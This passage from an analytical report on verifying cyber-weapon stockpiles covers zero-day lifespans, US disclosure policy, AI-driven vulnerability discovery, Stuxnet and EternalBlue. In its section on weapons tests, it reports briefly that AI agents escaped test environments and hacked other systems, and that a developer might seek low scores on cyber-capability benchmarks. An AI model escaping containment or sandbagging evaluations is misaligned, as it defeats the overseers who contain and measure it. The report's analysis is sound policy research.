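Part of the explanation is that the 5.7 percent is a median, which a few years with very high losses hardly affect. The yearly losses had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, more than the median. For 30-day checks the median was zero, and compounding that figure would imply that zero-days never expire. The yearly calculation also included exploits with rewritten code or an uncertain status in its total, whereas the survival analysis left them out.

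At 13.5 percent a year, the declared 100 would shrink to about 48 in five years, which fits the measured median life of five years much better than 75 does. A constant risk describes the average exploit fairly well. It implies that a quarter will die within 2.0 years and three quarters within 9.6, close to the measured 1.5 and 9.5. But it is a poor guide to any particular year. For example, the exploits for flaws that BUSBY found in 2010 did worse than those from any other year, possibly because software makers introduced new defences soon afterwards.

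These losses all happen without cheating. A student in another country publishes a flaw, or an engineer tidies up old code, and the state has one fewer weapon. It may not know until it next checks. The total can also rise by accident. BUSBY knew of a flaw in one system that it couldn't exploit in the 32-bit version. When the maker released a 64-bit version, BUSBY could exploit the flaw there, and the resulting exploit lasted more than five years.

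An inspector who returned after five years and found only 60 of the 100 declared exploits would have trouble telling whether the other 40 had stopped working or the state had moved them to another computer. Unexplained absences would be normal for zero-days, whereas a missile's unexplained absence was evidence of a violation under New START.

The state could report each exploit's death as it happened. It would lose nothing by reporting a patched flaw that was already public, and an inspector could confirm that the flaw had existed. But to show that the flaw had been among the original 100, the state would have needed to identify it while it was still secret. As a partial solution, the state could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each exploit in advance and reveal the matching file after the exploit's death. This would prove that the file had not changed since the declaration, but it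 would not reveal exploits that the state had never declared.

### What makes a cyber weapon last

Max Smeets, a political scientist, argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyber weapons are "transitory", meaning they can cause harm only for a limited time. Other weapons usually become obsolete over years, as a rival builds something better, but a cyber weapon can stop working overnight because the target has changed. Smeets attributes differences in how long cyber weapons last to the vulnerability, the means of access, the payload, and the skill of attacker and defender. The same exploit may last a week against a bank that updates every machine at once and a decade against a factory that can't stop its production line to install updates.

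Smeets argues that transitoriness favours the great powers, because they can afford to keep replacing what they lose. A cyber force has to keep buying new weapons just to maintain the size of its stock, whereas a navy pays for a ship once and then maintains it. At RAND's average life of 6.9 years, a stock of 100 exploits would need 14 or 15 new ones a year. BUSBY alone found between 10 and 29 a year from 2004 to 2013, so a rich state could easily afford that rate of replacement.

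An owner can make a weapon last longer, to some extent, by adapting an exploit to each new version of the software, keeping a spare for the same product, or going back to flaws that were useless when it first found them. Finding flaws in-house may also help. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those died after an average of 1.4 years, although the sample is small.

Using an exploit sparingly should also help it last, because every use gives the victim a chance to capture it. But there is less evidence for this than one would expect. None of the researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, though they seldom learn what customers do with them. They thought most exploits stopped working because of ordinary changes to the code. BUSBY's own records suggest otherwise, since outsiders made 75 flaws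 public and programmers unknowingly removed only 21.

### Could the United States count its own stock?

The United States uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to keep a new flaw secret or report it to the software's maker. "Equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some flaws were so dangerous that even the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main hacking agency, wanted to disclose them.

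Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency with a newly discovered zero-day submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat informs the other agencies, and any with an interest in the flaw can argue for keeping it secret or disclosing it. If they disagree, a board with members from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

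In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had published the main considerations in deciding whether to disclose a flaw, including how widely Americans use the vulnerable system, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The rediscovery rate bears directly on the last of these. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a process operating in good faith would rarely disclose anything from the NSA's stock. Ablon is more cautious. Low rediscovery may mean that flaws are hard to find, which favours keeping them, or that software contains so many flaws that disclosing one protects users very little. But even a small chance that an adversary finds the same flaw may be unacceptable if the damage would be severe enough.

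Officials have long refused to say how many zero-days the US government holds. When the RAND study appeared, some experts put the number at about 200, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*. Jason Healey, a former White House official, had estimated in 2016 that it was in the dozens.

In its first public figures, reported by the journalist Kim Zetter, the government said it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, including ten it had kept after an earlier review. It didn't say how many it was still keeping. If the other 29 were about 90 percent of that year's new finds, the share officials have said in the past that it discloses, the government kept about three. Three new flaws a year with an average life of 6.9 years would sustain a stock of about 20. But the disclosure of ten old ones suggests either that the stock was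 shrinking or that the 90 percent figure no longer holds. Outsiders can defend almost any estimate of the stock between 20 and 200.

Government auditors with full clearance would do better. They could start from the secretariat's files and ask each agency what it had kept. Their count would still miss some capabilities, because the process has exceptions, including one for flaws that an agency has promised a supplier it will keep secret. Some agencies also don't know which flaw they are using. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor, reportedly about $1 million, to unlock an iPhone, and then said it could not submit the vulnerability for review because it had bought only the use of the tool.

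The auditors would also have to check which of the listed flaws still worked. RAND's analysts could not determine this for about 12 percent of BUSBY's collection, even with a cooperative owner and good documentation. The auditors should leave fewer cases unresolved, because they could run the exploits, which RAND mostly could not. A government could probably count its own stock accurately enough to manage it, but it could not show a foreign inspector the same files without revealing the flaws.

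### When AI finds the flaws

RAND's figures describe a period when people found most vulnerabilities, with some help from automated testing tools. AI systems now find them in large numbers, and Healey and Daniel argue that the coming surge requires changes to how the United States decides which flaws to keep secret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a measurable change in the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Kovacs (2026), describing Google's analysis, notes that the flaws AI finds are also more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on a distant machine. Such flaws are among the most valuable to an intelligence agency.

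There are good reasons to expect existing stocks of exploits to become unusable sooner. Schneier (2026), who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, observed in September that software makers were issuing unprecedented numbers of patches, which he sees as AI helping defenders more than attackers. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises the cryptographer Matthew Green's account of what this means for governments. Police and intelligence agencies buy hacking tools because encryption keeps them out of suspects' phones. If phone makers use AI to search their own code continuously, the agencies will be competing for the same flaws with the companies that can fix them.

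The loss could be sudden. Suppose a government has an exploit for a flaw in software that runs on millions of websites, and researchers using AI find the same flaw and report it. Once the maker releases a patch, the exploit stops working on every server whose owner updates promptly.

The same patch would help other attackers exploit servers that have not installed it. AI is good at reconstructing an exploit from a patch, so Schneier expects attackers to have one as soon as the update appears. A zero-day patched this way becomes an N-day that many more attackers could use.

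There is also considerable evidence that stocks are replaced faster. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a veteran of the field, predicted that much high-impact research would soon consist of pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days. That would shorten the slowest part of BUSBY's work, the search for a flaw worth exploiting. According to July 2026 figures from the Zero Day Clock, a tracking project cited by IT Brief UK, more than 80 percent of the exploits detected in real attacks targeted flaws that were unknown or undisclosed at the time. That is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of zero-days, but the figure covers only detected attacks and is little help in estimating how many zero-days any one state has in reserve.

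So both are probably happening, and a simple calculation shows what this would do to a declared number. In a steady state, the size of a stock equals the number of new exploits per year multiplied by their average life:

14.5 per year × 6.9 years ≈ 100

If AI tripled the rate of discovery for everyone, the state would find 43.5 exploits a year, but each would last only 2.3 years on average, so its stock would still be 100. After five years, about 11 of the original exploits would remain, compared with 48 at the old rate. The total the state declared would still be correct.

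The two effects need not stay in balance. Schneier expects the number of discoveries to keep rising as the models improve and then fall as they run out of flaws to find, though he doesn't know when. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, gives a reason the supply could run out. Human researchers sample a program's flaws sparsely, so two teams seldom find the same one. AI can search much more densely, and the more completely each side searches, the more their finds overlap. A secret flaw would then be unlikely to stay secret. Chauvin expects this to favour defence in the long run but predicts a bumpy 2026 and 2027, because organisations install patches slowly.

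That delay may matter more than the rate of discovery. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the response to vulnerabilities found by AI. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the official promises overblown, but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

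Faster discovery also doesn't protect products that no longer receive patches. Thirteen of BUSBY's exploits were already "immortal" for this reason, and Ablon and Bogart warned that old versions often remain in use in industrial control systems. If flaws in phones and browsers become scarce, states that want long-lasting exploits have an incentive to collect flaws in ageing industrial equipment and forgotten routers, where even a published vulnerability can remain exploitable until someone replaces the machine.

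## Stuxnet: a weapon tested out of sight

The best-studied attack on industrial equipment is Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A small Belarusian antivirus company came across it in June 2010. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, a larger antivirus firm, later found an older version and concluded in *Stuxnet 0.5* that development had begun by November 2005. Stuxnet's makers therefore had more than four years to write it, try it on real centrifuges and use it before outsiders knew it existed.

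### What it was built to do

A gas centrifuge is a tall tube that spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate out the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need. Natanz used an obsolete model, the IR-1, in groups of 164 called cascades. The machines broke so often that Iran installed valves to isolate the broken ones while the rest kept running.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks in the code. The older one closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors. Meanwhile, it replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop so that operators in the control room saw nothing unusual. The newer one, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed about once a month, either spinning them a third too fast for fifteen minutes or slowing them almost to a halt and then bringing them back up to speed.

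Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, thinks the attackers held back deliberately. The older attack could have ruined hundreds of machines at once, but Iran's engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily, and Iran had thousands of spares. Participants in the operation gave the *New York Times* a similar account, saying they wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence (Sanger, 2012, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*). Sanger's sources, all unnamed, describe Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli project.

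Stuxnet spread between Windows computers through USB sticks and local networks. It looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors. When it reached a controller, it checked what was attached. The attack on motor speeds required a particular Siemens processor, a particular communications module, and enough frequency converters (the power supplies that set a motor's speed) of two makes, one Finnish and one Iranian.

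The code also gave the motors' normal frequency as 1,064 hertz. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) recognised this as the IR-1's nominal frequency, which an official whose government tracked Iran's programme had told their institute in 2008.

On other computers, Stuxnet hid itself, tried to contact its operators' server and copied itself to more machines, but it didn't sabotage any equipment. A bottling plant's controller, for example, would have failed the worm's equipment check, so the plant would have kept running normally.

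### How firm the numbers are

The count of infected computers is fairly reliable. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* estimated about 100,000 by late September 2010, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Symantec monitored the messages that infected machines sent to the attackers' servers, so it missed machines with no internet connection. It also stopped seeing new Iranian infections on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked the traffic.

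Almost none of these infections did any physical harm. Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* cited a company statement that customers had reported infections in 15 plants by the end of August 2010, with no known effect on production. Siemens (2021) later reported a total of 24 infected computers with its automation software and said it knew of no damaged plants. That total evidently leaves out Natanz, since Iran was very unlikely to report the fault to Siemens.

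The usual figure for damaged centrifuges, about 1,000, is much less firm. Albright and colleagues inferred it from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor the Natanz plant. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, at least 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant had serious problems, and Iran replaced about 1,000 machines around that time. Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary. A bad batch of parts might also have caused the failures, and they could not confirm that the plant had the frequency converters Stuxnet targeted.

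The evidence for how many centrifuges were removed is stronger than the evidence for why. Warrick reported in the *Washington Post* article *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that, according to diplomats with access to IAEA files, the agency had seen 900 to 1,000 centrifuges leave the plant. But in normal use, about ten percent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail each year. A plant with 8,700 of them might lose more than 400 in six months without any sabotage, so Stuxnet may not have caused all the losses.

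Sanger's sources also disagree with the IAEA data about the date. They place the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the weeks after Stuxnet's discovery in the summer of 2010, several months after the removals that the inspectors recorded. Reports of the share lost range from a tenth to a fifth, but they may describe the same loss, with some dividing it by the 9,000 centrifuges installed and others by the 5,000 spinning.

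Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Yet Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. The stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can say by how much.

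### How its makers tested it

The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant. According to Sanger, the operation began in 2006 with a smaller program called a beacon, though Symantec's evidence suggests that somebody had started earlier. Over several months the beacon mapped the plant's controllers and their connections to the centrifuges and sent the results to the NSA. The attackers apparently learned things that the IAEA didn't know. Its inspectors visited regularly, but Iran had never told them which frequency converters it used or let them examine the control equipment closely.

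Next the attackers needed centrifuges on which to test the worm. Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003 and surrendered machines of the same Pakistani design as Iran's, which the United States kept at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. The attackers borrowed some, built replicas and ran the worm against them until the machines destroyed themselves. They spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff wouldn't guess its purpose. Near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, officials laid the rubble of one centrifuge on a table in the White House Situation Room.

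Israel also tested the worm, according to unnamed experts in *Israeli desert complex crucial to undermining Iran's nuclear ascent* (2011), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Hindu. They said the tests took place at Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons programme, on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's.

It is unclear how big the replica was. Sanger's article describes small-scale tests at scattered sites, whereas WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), based on an interview with him, describes a full-scale copy of Natanz. Langner concluded from the code that the testers must have had a complete working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. Symantec thought the attackers would have needed at least a copy of the control equipment, but presented this as speculation. Aanonsen warns in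 *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025) that the whole record depends on opaque and selectively available sources. Still, the officials and the people who analyzed the code agree that the attackers needed real equipment to test on.

### What an outsider could have seen

A satellite passing over Tennessee or Dimona would have photographed nuclear sites that had been there for decades. A centrifuge breaking apart is violent up close, but no distant seismometer would detect it. An inspector admitted to the Tennessee laboratory would have found Libyan centrifuges, which the United States was known to keep there, and would have had to read the code to learn what the tests were for.

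Even access to the code might not have been enough to identify the weapon. In 2007 somebody submitted a sample of the older version to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. No antivirus company understood what it was until years later. Langner says it looked like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers, and that only an extreme forensic effort would have revealed its purpose at the time.

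IAEA inspectors were also present at the enrichment plant where the attackers used the weapon. The agency had cameras on every entrance, and its staff examined the broken centrifuges that came out. They counted the machines but could not establish why they had failed.

### Nuclear, missile, cyber and AI tests compared

| Step | Nuclear weapon | Missile | Cyber weapon | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
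| Preparation | Crews dig a shaft or tunnel, which satellites can photograph | Crews bring the missile to a launch site | Engineers copy the target's computers on a private network, called a range | Engineers give the model tools and practice tasks in a data centre |
| The test | The explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive particles | The missile flies in view of foreign radar | The program attacks the copy | The model works through the tasks |
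| Recording the result | Instruments at the site measure the blast | The missile radios its readings home, and others can record the signal | The results stay on the testers' computers | The developer's computers keep logs |
| What a rival learns unaided | Time, place and approximate size | Range, flight path and sometimes engine performance | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

A worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Its sensors pick up radioactive particles and waves travelling through the ground, the sea and the air, and analysts work out where these came from. Baker found no known major failure in the network's record, although the comprehensive test ban it was built to verify has never entered into force.

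Ambiguous signals were one obstacle to an earlier attempt at a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements rather than seismologists' estimates. Each reflected how much doubt a government could accept, given that every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

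Seismographs gave the two sides a list of suspicious tremors, each with a time and a place, so they could bargain over how many to visit. A government worried about cyber tests has no such list. Without some sign of where to send inspectors, it would gain little from inspections, however many it was allowed each year.

Missile tests are harder to hide than cyber tests. A missile has to fly a long way, and it radios its readings back because the instruments may not survive the landing. Encryption can hide the contents, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely prohibited it in their 1991 treaty on strategic arms so that each could study the other's tests. Cyber testers can disconnect their test range from the internet without any loss to the test, and from outside the range looks like a room full of computers.

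AI developers also test their models out of sight, but they leave more for an inspector to examine. Daley points out that data centres and their power supplies are large and visible, and that an agreement could require their operators to hand over logs of chip use. Special hardware might even certify that use without revealing training secrets. But he is mainly concerned with large training runs. A test of a model's hacking skill may occupy only a small part of a data centre, and would probably look like ordinary work for customers in the logs. The developer's own transcripts would show what the model had attempted, if the developer kept them and agreed to share them.

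Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have examined some models before release, with the developers' cooperation. This helps a government understand those developers' products, but gives a rival little it can check for itself. An AI test can occasionally become visible by accident. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

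### What is lost without visible tests

Visible tests give warning because they usually come before a weapon is ready. A government that watches a rival's missile fail twice and then succeed has time to respond. Iran's first sign of Stuxnet was broken centrifuges, which it did not connect to an attack. Nuclear weapons don't always come with this warning either, since the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing that design.

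Weapons tests also let states check each other's declarations. Under the more demanding treaties between Washington and Moscow, Baker explains, each side tracked the other's missile tests by radar. If a state declares that a missile has a short range and radar tracks it across an ocean, the declaration is false. But a state could declare that it has no tools for attacking power stations and then test one without any foreign sensor detecting it.

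Third, visible tests let negotiators limit testing instead of weapons. A test ban avoids the problem of counting warheads, and it slows the development of new designs because nobody can be sure that untested ones work. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a threshold that seismographs could help to check. The cyber equivalent might be a ban on attacking replicas of power stations. Outsiders could not observe violations, and there is no obvious way to set a threshold because cyber weapons have no equivalent of yield.

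Such a limit is at least conceivable for AI models. One of Baker's example rules would require developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. But a developer who wants to continue has a reason to get a low score, and the score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's ability.

### Could the replicas give a tester away?

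However, Stuxnet's history suggests that some cyber weapons could be detected during development. If a weapon tailored to one plant has to be tried on a working copy of that plant, somebody must buy or build the copy, and others may notice. Langner considers a complete enrichment test bed beyond the reach of criminals and terrorists. The copy also has to be updated when the plant changes. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the older attack useless, so keeping the weapon usable would have required fresh intelligence and more testing. Baker lists the monitoring of purchases among the methods of nuclear verification, and a state could watch for a rival acquiring equipment that it has no other reason to own.

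This argument is good where the equipment is rare, but even then a purchase may have an innocent explanation. The Libyan centrifuges reached Tennessee through a disarmament deal. In 2008 the Idaho National Laboratory studied weaknesses in Siemens controllers together with Siemens, which called the project routine work to protect its products. The *New York Times* noted in its report on Dimona that the project also gave the laboratory a chance to find the holes that Stuxnet later used. A rival who noticed either activity would have had trouble proving that it was part of a weapons test. The press learned about the trials at Dimona from people rather than sensors, and only after Stuxnet was public.

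Most targets are also much more ordinary than Natanz. The pump controllers in a city waterworks are sold by catalogue, and an order for two of them would not attract attention. Langner expects imitators to choose ordinary infrastructure, which is plentiful and easier to attack, and to accept less precision and reliability. An attacker who only wants to stop the pumps for a day needs far less rehearsal than one who wants to wear out centrifuges for months unnoticed. The need for replicas therefore probably limits who can build something as refined as Stuxnet, and replicas give spies something to look for. But a treaty that relied on spotting replicas would miss most of the simpler weapons, because their makers can test them on equipment that any engineering firm might own.

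## EternalBlue and NotPetya: stolen code, reuse and unpredictable damage

A state doesn't have to build or test an exploit if it can copy someone else's. In May and June 2017, two cyberattacks spread around the world with the help of an exploit that the NSA had reportedly written. Western governments blamed North Korea for the first and Russia for the second.

### From the NSA to WannaCry and NotPetya

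The exploit, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service to let an attacker run commands on a remote computer without its user clicking on anything. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. One former employee compared gathering intelligence with it to "fishing with dynamite". At first it crashed target computers so often that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, and a senior supervisor had to approve each target.

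Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret. The US government has never officially acknowledged its role (Gaudion 2024, *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*), so this history depends on accounts from former officials, journalists and Microsoft.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools online. The NSA learned that EternalBlue had also been stolen and warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, according to International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. EternalBlue was therefore already an N-day when it became public.

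WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each computer it infected and demanded a ransom, though paying did not unlock them. British officials blamed North Korea in October, The Hill reported. The United States also blamed North Korea on 19 December, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

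NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers had taken over the update servers of a small Ukrainian firm that makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by almost everyone who files taxes in the country. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was to destroy data, and no key existed to recover it, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018).

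In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Independent reported that Moscow denied responsibility and pointed out that the attack had also hit Russian computers. The state oil company Rosneft was among the victims, but that is weak evidence of innocence because NotPetya spread far beyond its targets.

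### How a copy gets out

Secret code can leak when outsiders steal it, when an insider takes it home, or when a victim captures it during an attack. Former officials said in 2017 that it was unclear how the Shadow Brokers had obtained the NSA's tools. The tools were identical to some that a contractor, Harold Martin, was accused of taking. He had allegedly removed almost all of the agency's hacking tools over several years.

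A victim who records the traffic during an attack may be able to reconstruct the exploit and use it. One former NSA employee feared this, telling the Washington Post that a target who discovered EternalBlue could have turned it against the whole US Defense Department.

However the code gets out, the original holder still has it. When somebody copied EternalBlue, the NSA kept its own copy, so an inspector who counted the agency's files before and after the theft would have found no difference. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen (Fortune, 2017). But if thieves took ten Tomahawks from a depot, the depot would have ten fewer, somebody would notice, and the number of missiles in the world would stay the same.

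A missile also destroys itself when it hits its target. The enemy may learn something from the wreckage, but needs factories and materials to build another. Using an exploit doesn't destroy it, and a rival who captures it may be able to run it the same day. Finding the same flaw independently could have taken that rival years.

The comparison with missiles also fails because Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue used, as VICE pointed out in an article quoting the security scholar Thomas Rid. No similar repair to a missile's targets would disable a stolen Tomahawk. Exposing an exploit therefore multiplies the copies but may also shorten the useful life of every copy, including the original holder's.

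Smith argued that governments should stop stockpiling software flaws they cannot protect from theft. A numerical limit might have left less to steal, but one stolen file was enough for both attacks. A treaty would also have counted that file as an American weapon, although governments blamed the damage on North Korea and Russia, which they believed had used the file without needing to develop it.

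### What limits reuse

The March patch protected computers from EternalBlue if their owners had installed it. WannaCry struck about two months after the patch and NotPetya more than three months after it, and many computers were still unpatched both times.

Skill matters too, though a leak reduces how much of it an attacker needs. The Shadow Brokers released a finished exploit, not just a description of the flaw, so even a novice could use it. But EternalBlue alone only gets an attacker into a computer. WannaCry's developers added code to copy the program from machine to machine and encrypt files. In the PrEP model, the NSA supplied the exploit, and North Korea supplied the propagation method and the payload.

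Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, told reporters that the North Koreans "took a vulnerability, modified it into a weapon". This understates how much of the work the NSA had already done. The ransom scheme was the North Koreans' own part, and Bossert thought it had earned them little, because victims stopped paying once they heard that payment did not unlock their computers.

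The attackers behind NotPetya combined the stolen EternalBlue code with Mimikatz, a program that the French researcher Benjamin Delpy had published in 2011 to show that Windows left users' passwords in a computer's memory. NotPetya could enter an unpatched computer with EternalBlue, collect the passwords there, and use them to log in to patched computers. The attackers had also gained access to M.E.Doc's update servers themselves, without the help of a leak.

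The more specialised stolen code is, the more an attacker must adapt it. EternalBlue needed little adaptation because it worked on several versions of Windows, which offices everywhere use. Stuxnet's payload, by contrast, could damage only one kind of plant. Reinhold and Reuter, two computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt, note in *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model* that attackers often build cyber weapons from interchangeable parts, so they can join an old payload to whichever exploit suits the next target. General-purpose exploits are therefore the most useful parts to steal, since attackers can reuse them with different payloads.

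### Why the damage has no yield

The yield of a bomb allows a fairly good prediction of how far its blast will reach. If two bombs explode at equivalent heights, the distance at which the blast has a given strength follows a cube-root rule:

R = R₁ × W^(1/3)

Here *W* is the yield in kilotons and *R₁* is the distance for a one-kiloton bomb. Eight kilotons reach twice as far as one, and a thousand kilotons reach ten times as far.

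A bomb's yield describes the bomb itself, so it stays the same whichever city the bomb is aimed at. It does not predict deaths, since a bomb over a desert may kill nobody. New START did not limit yield, and it could count warheads of different sizes as equal partly because any strategic warhead can devastate a large part of a city. A count of exploits does not guarantee that each one can do serious damage.

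EternalBlue's effects ranged from secret intelligence gathering to the losses caused by WannaCry and NotPetya. They differed partly because the attackers attached different payloads and NotPetya also used stolen passwords. The effects of one program on one day are therefore a better test of how much the damage from the same code can vary.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 were not classed as infected but reported disruption, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution. All the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Better firewall management would also have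 protected these organisations.

The damage also depended on timing, and Bossert admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky". WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address and did not lock the computer if it got an answer. A security researcher activated this "kill switch" on the evening of 12 May. Of the 34 trusts with locked computers, 29 were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England. NHS England believes more organisations there were infected because WannaCry reached them earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had computers that contacted the address but were not locked, possibly because the infection arrived after the switch was on.

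A simple formula separates the causes:

damage = N × u × r × c

*N* is the number of computers running the vulnerable software, *u* is the share without the patch, *r* is the share of unpatched computers that the program reaches before someone stops it, and *c* is the average loss per infected computer. Suppose ten million computers run the software, a tenth are unpatched, the program reaches a fifth of those, and each infection costs $10,000. The damage is *N* × *u* × *r* × *c*, or $2 billion. If owners patch all but 2 percent of the computers, the same program does $400 million of damage, or less, because it also has fewer machines to spread from. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue in 2014, before any patch existed, *u* would have been 100 percent and the damage $20 billion.

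An attacker can influence *r* by making the program spread by itself, and *c* by choosing a destructive payload. The other two numbers depend on the software's users. Bossert similarly thought the map of WannaCry's victims reflected the quality of their defences rather than the attacker's intent.

NotPetya shows how much the links between networks can matter. Maersk, a Danish company with almost a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odessa office, and that was enough to let NotPetya in. Staff took more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and 17 of its 76 port terminals, from Los Angeles to Mumbai, stopped working normally. NotPetya spread much faster than people could respond, bringing down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

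Maersk's recovery depended on a backup of its domain controllers, the servers that decide who may log in to a network. The only usable copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, according to Smarter MSP. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send it, and nobody in the office had a British visa. So an employee carried the disk to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew with it to London, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018). Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) put Maersk's loss at $300 million. The loss would probably have been higher without the power cut in Ghana, and nobody could have predicted that power cut by reading NotPetya's code.

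### How firm the totals are

Even after the attacks, nobody could say very precisely how much damage they had done. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gave a higher count of infected computers than the British auditors. For NotPetya, the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* gave a much lower loss than the White House assessment that Bossert confirmed to WIRED. An estimate in the Washington Free Beacon fell between the two.

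| Attack | What the figure covers | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WannaCry | Infected computers | More than 200,000 in at least 100 countries | National Audit Office |
| WannaCry | Infected computers | More than 300,000 in 150 countries | MPR News |
| WannaCry | Losses | Hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly billions | U.S. Department of Justice |
| WannaCry | Losses | $4 billion to $8 billion | WIRED |
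| NotPetya | Computers wiped in Ukraine | 10 percent of the country's total, by one official's estimate | WIRED |
| NotPetya | Losses of three victims | Nearly $1 billion | U.S. Department of Justice |
| NotPetya | Losses of major international businesses | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade |
| NotPetya | Losses of companies | More than $1.2 billion | Washington Free Beacon |
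| NotPetya | Total losses | More than $10 billion | WIRED |

Some of these figures measure different things, so they don't all contradict one another. The three victims in the American indictment alone lost almost $1 billion, so "hundreds of millions" looks too low as a total. The $10 billion figure is more plausible but hard to check. Axios cited an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If both figures were right, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, about 7 percent of its economic output that year. That seems too high, and ESET's percentage may describe infected machines rather than money.

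### Severity scores

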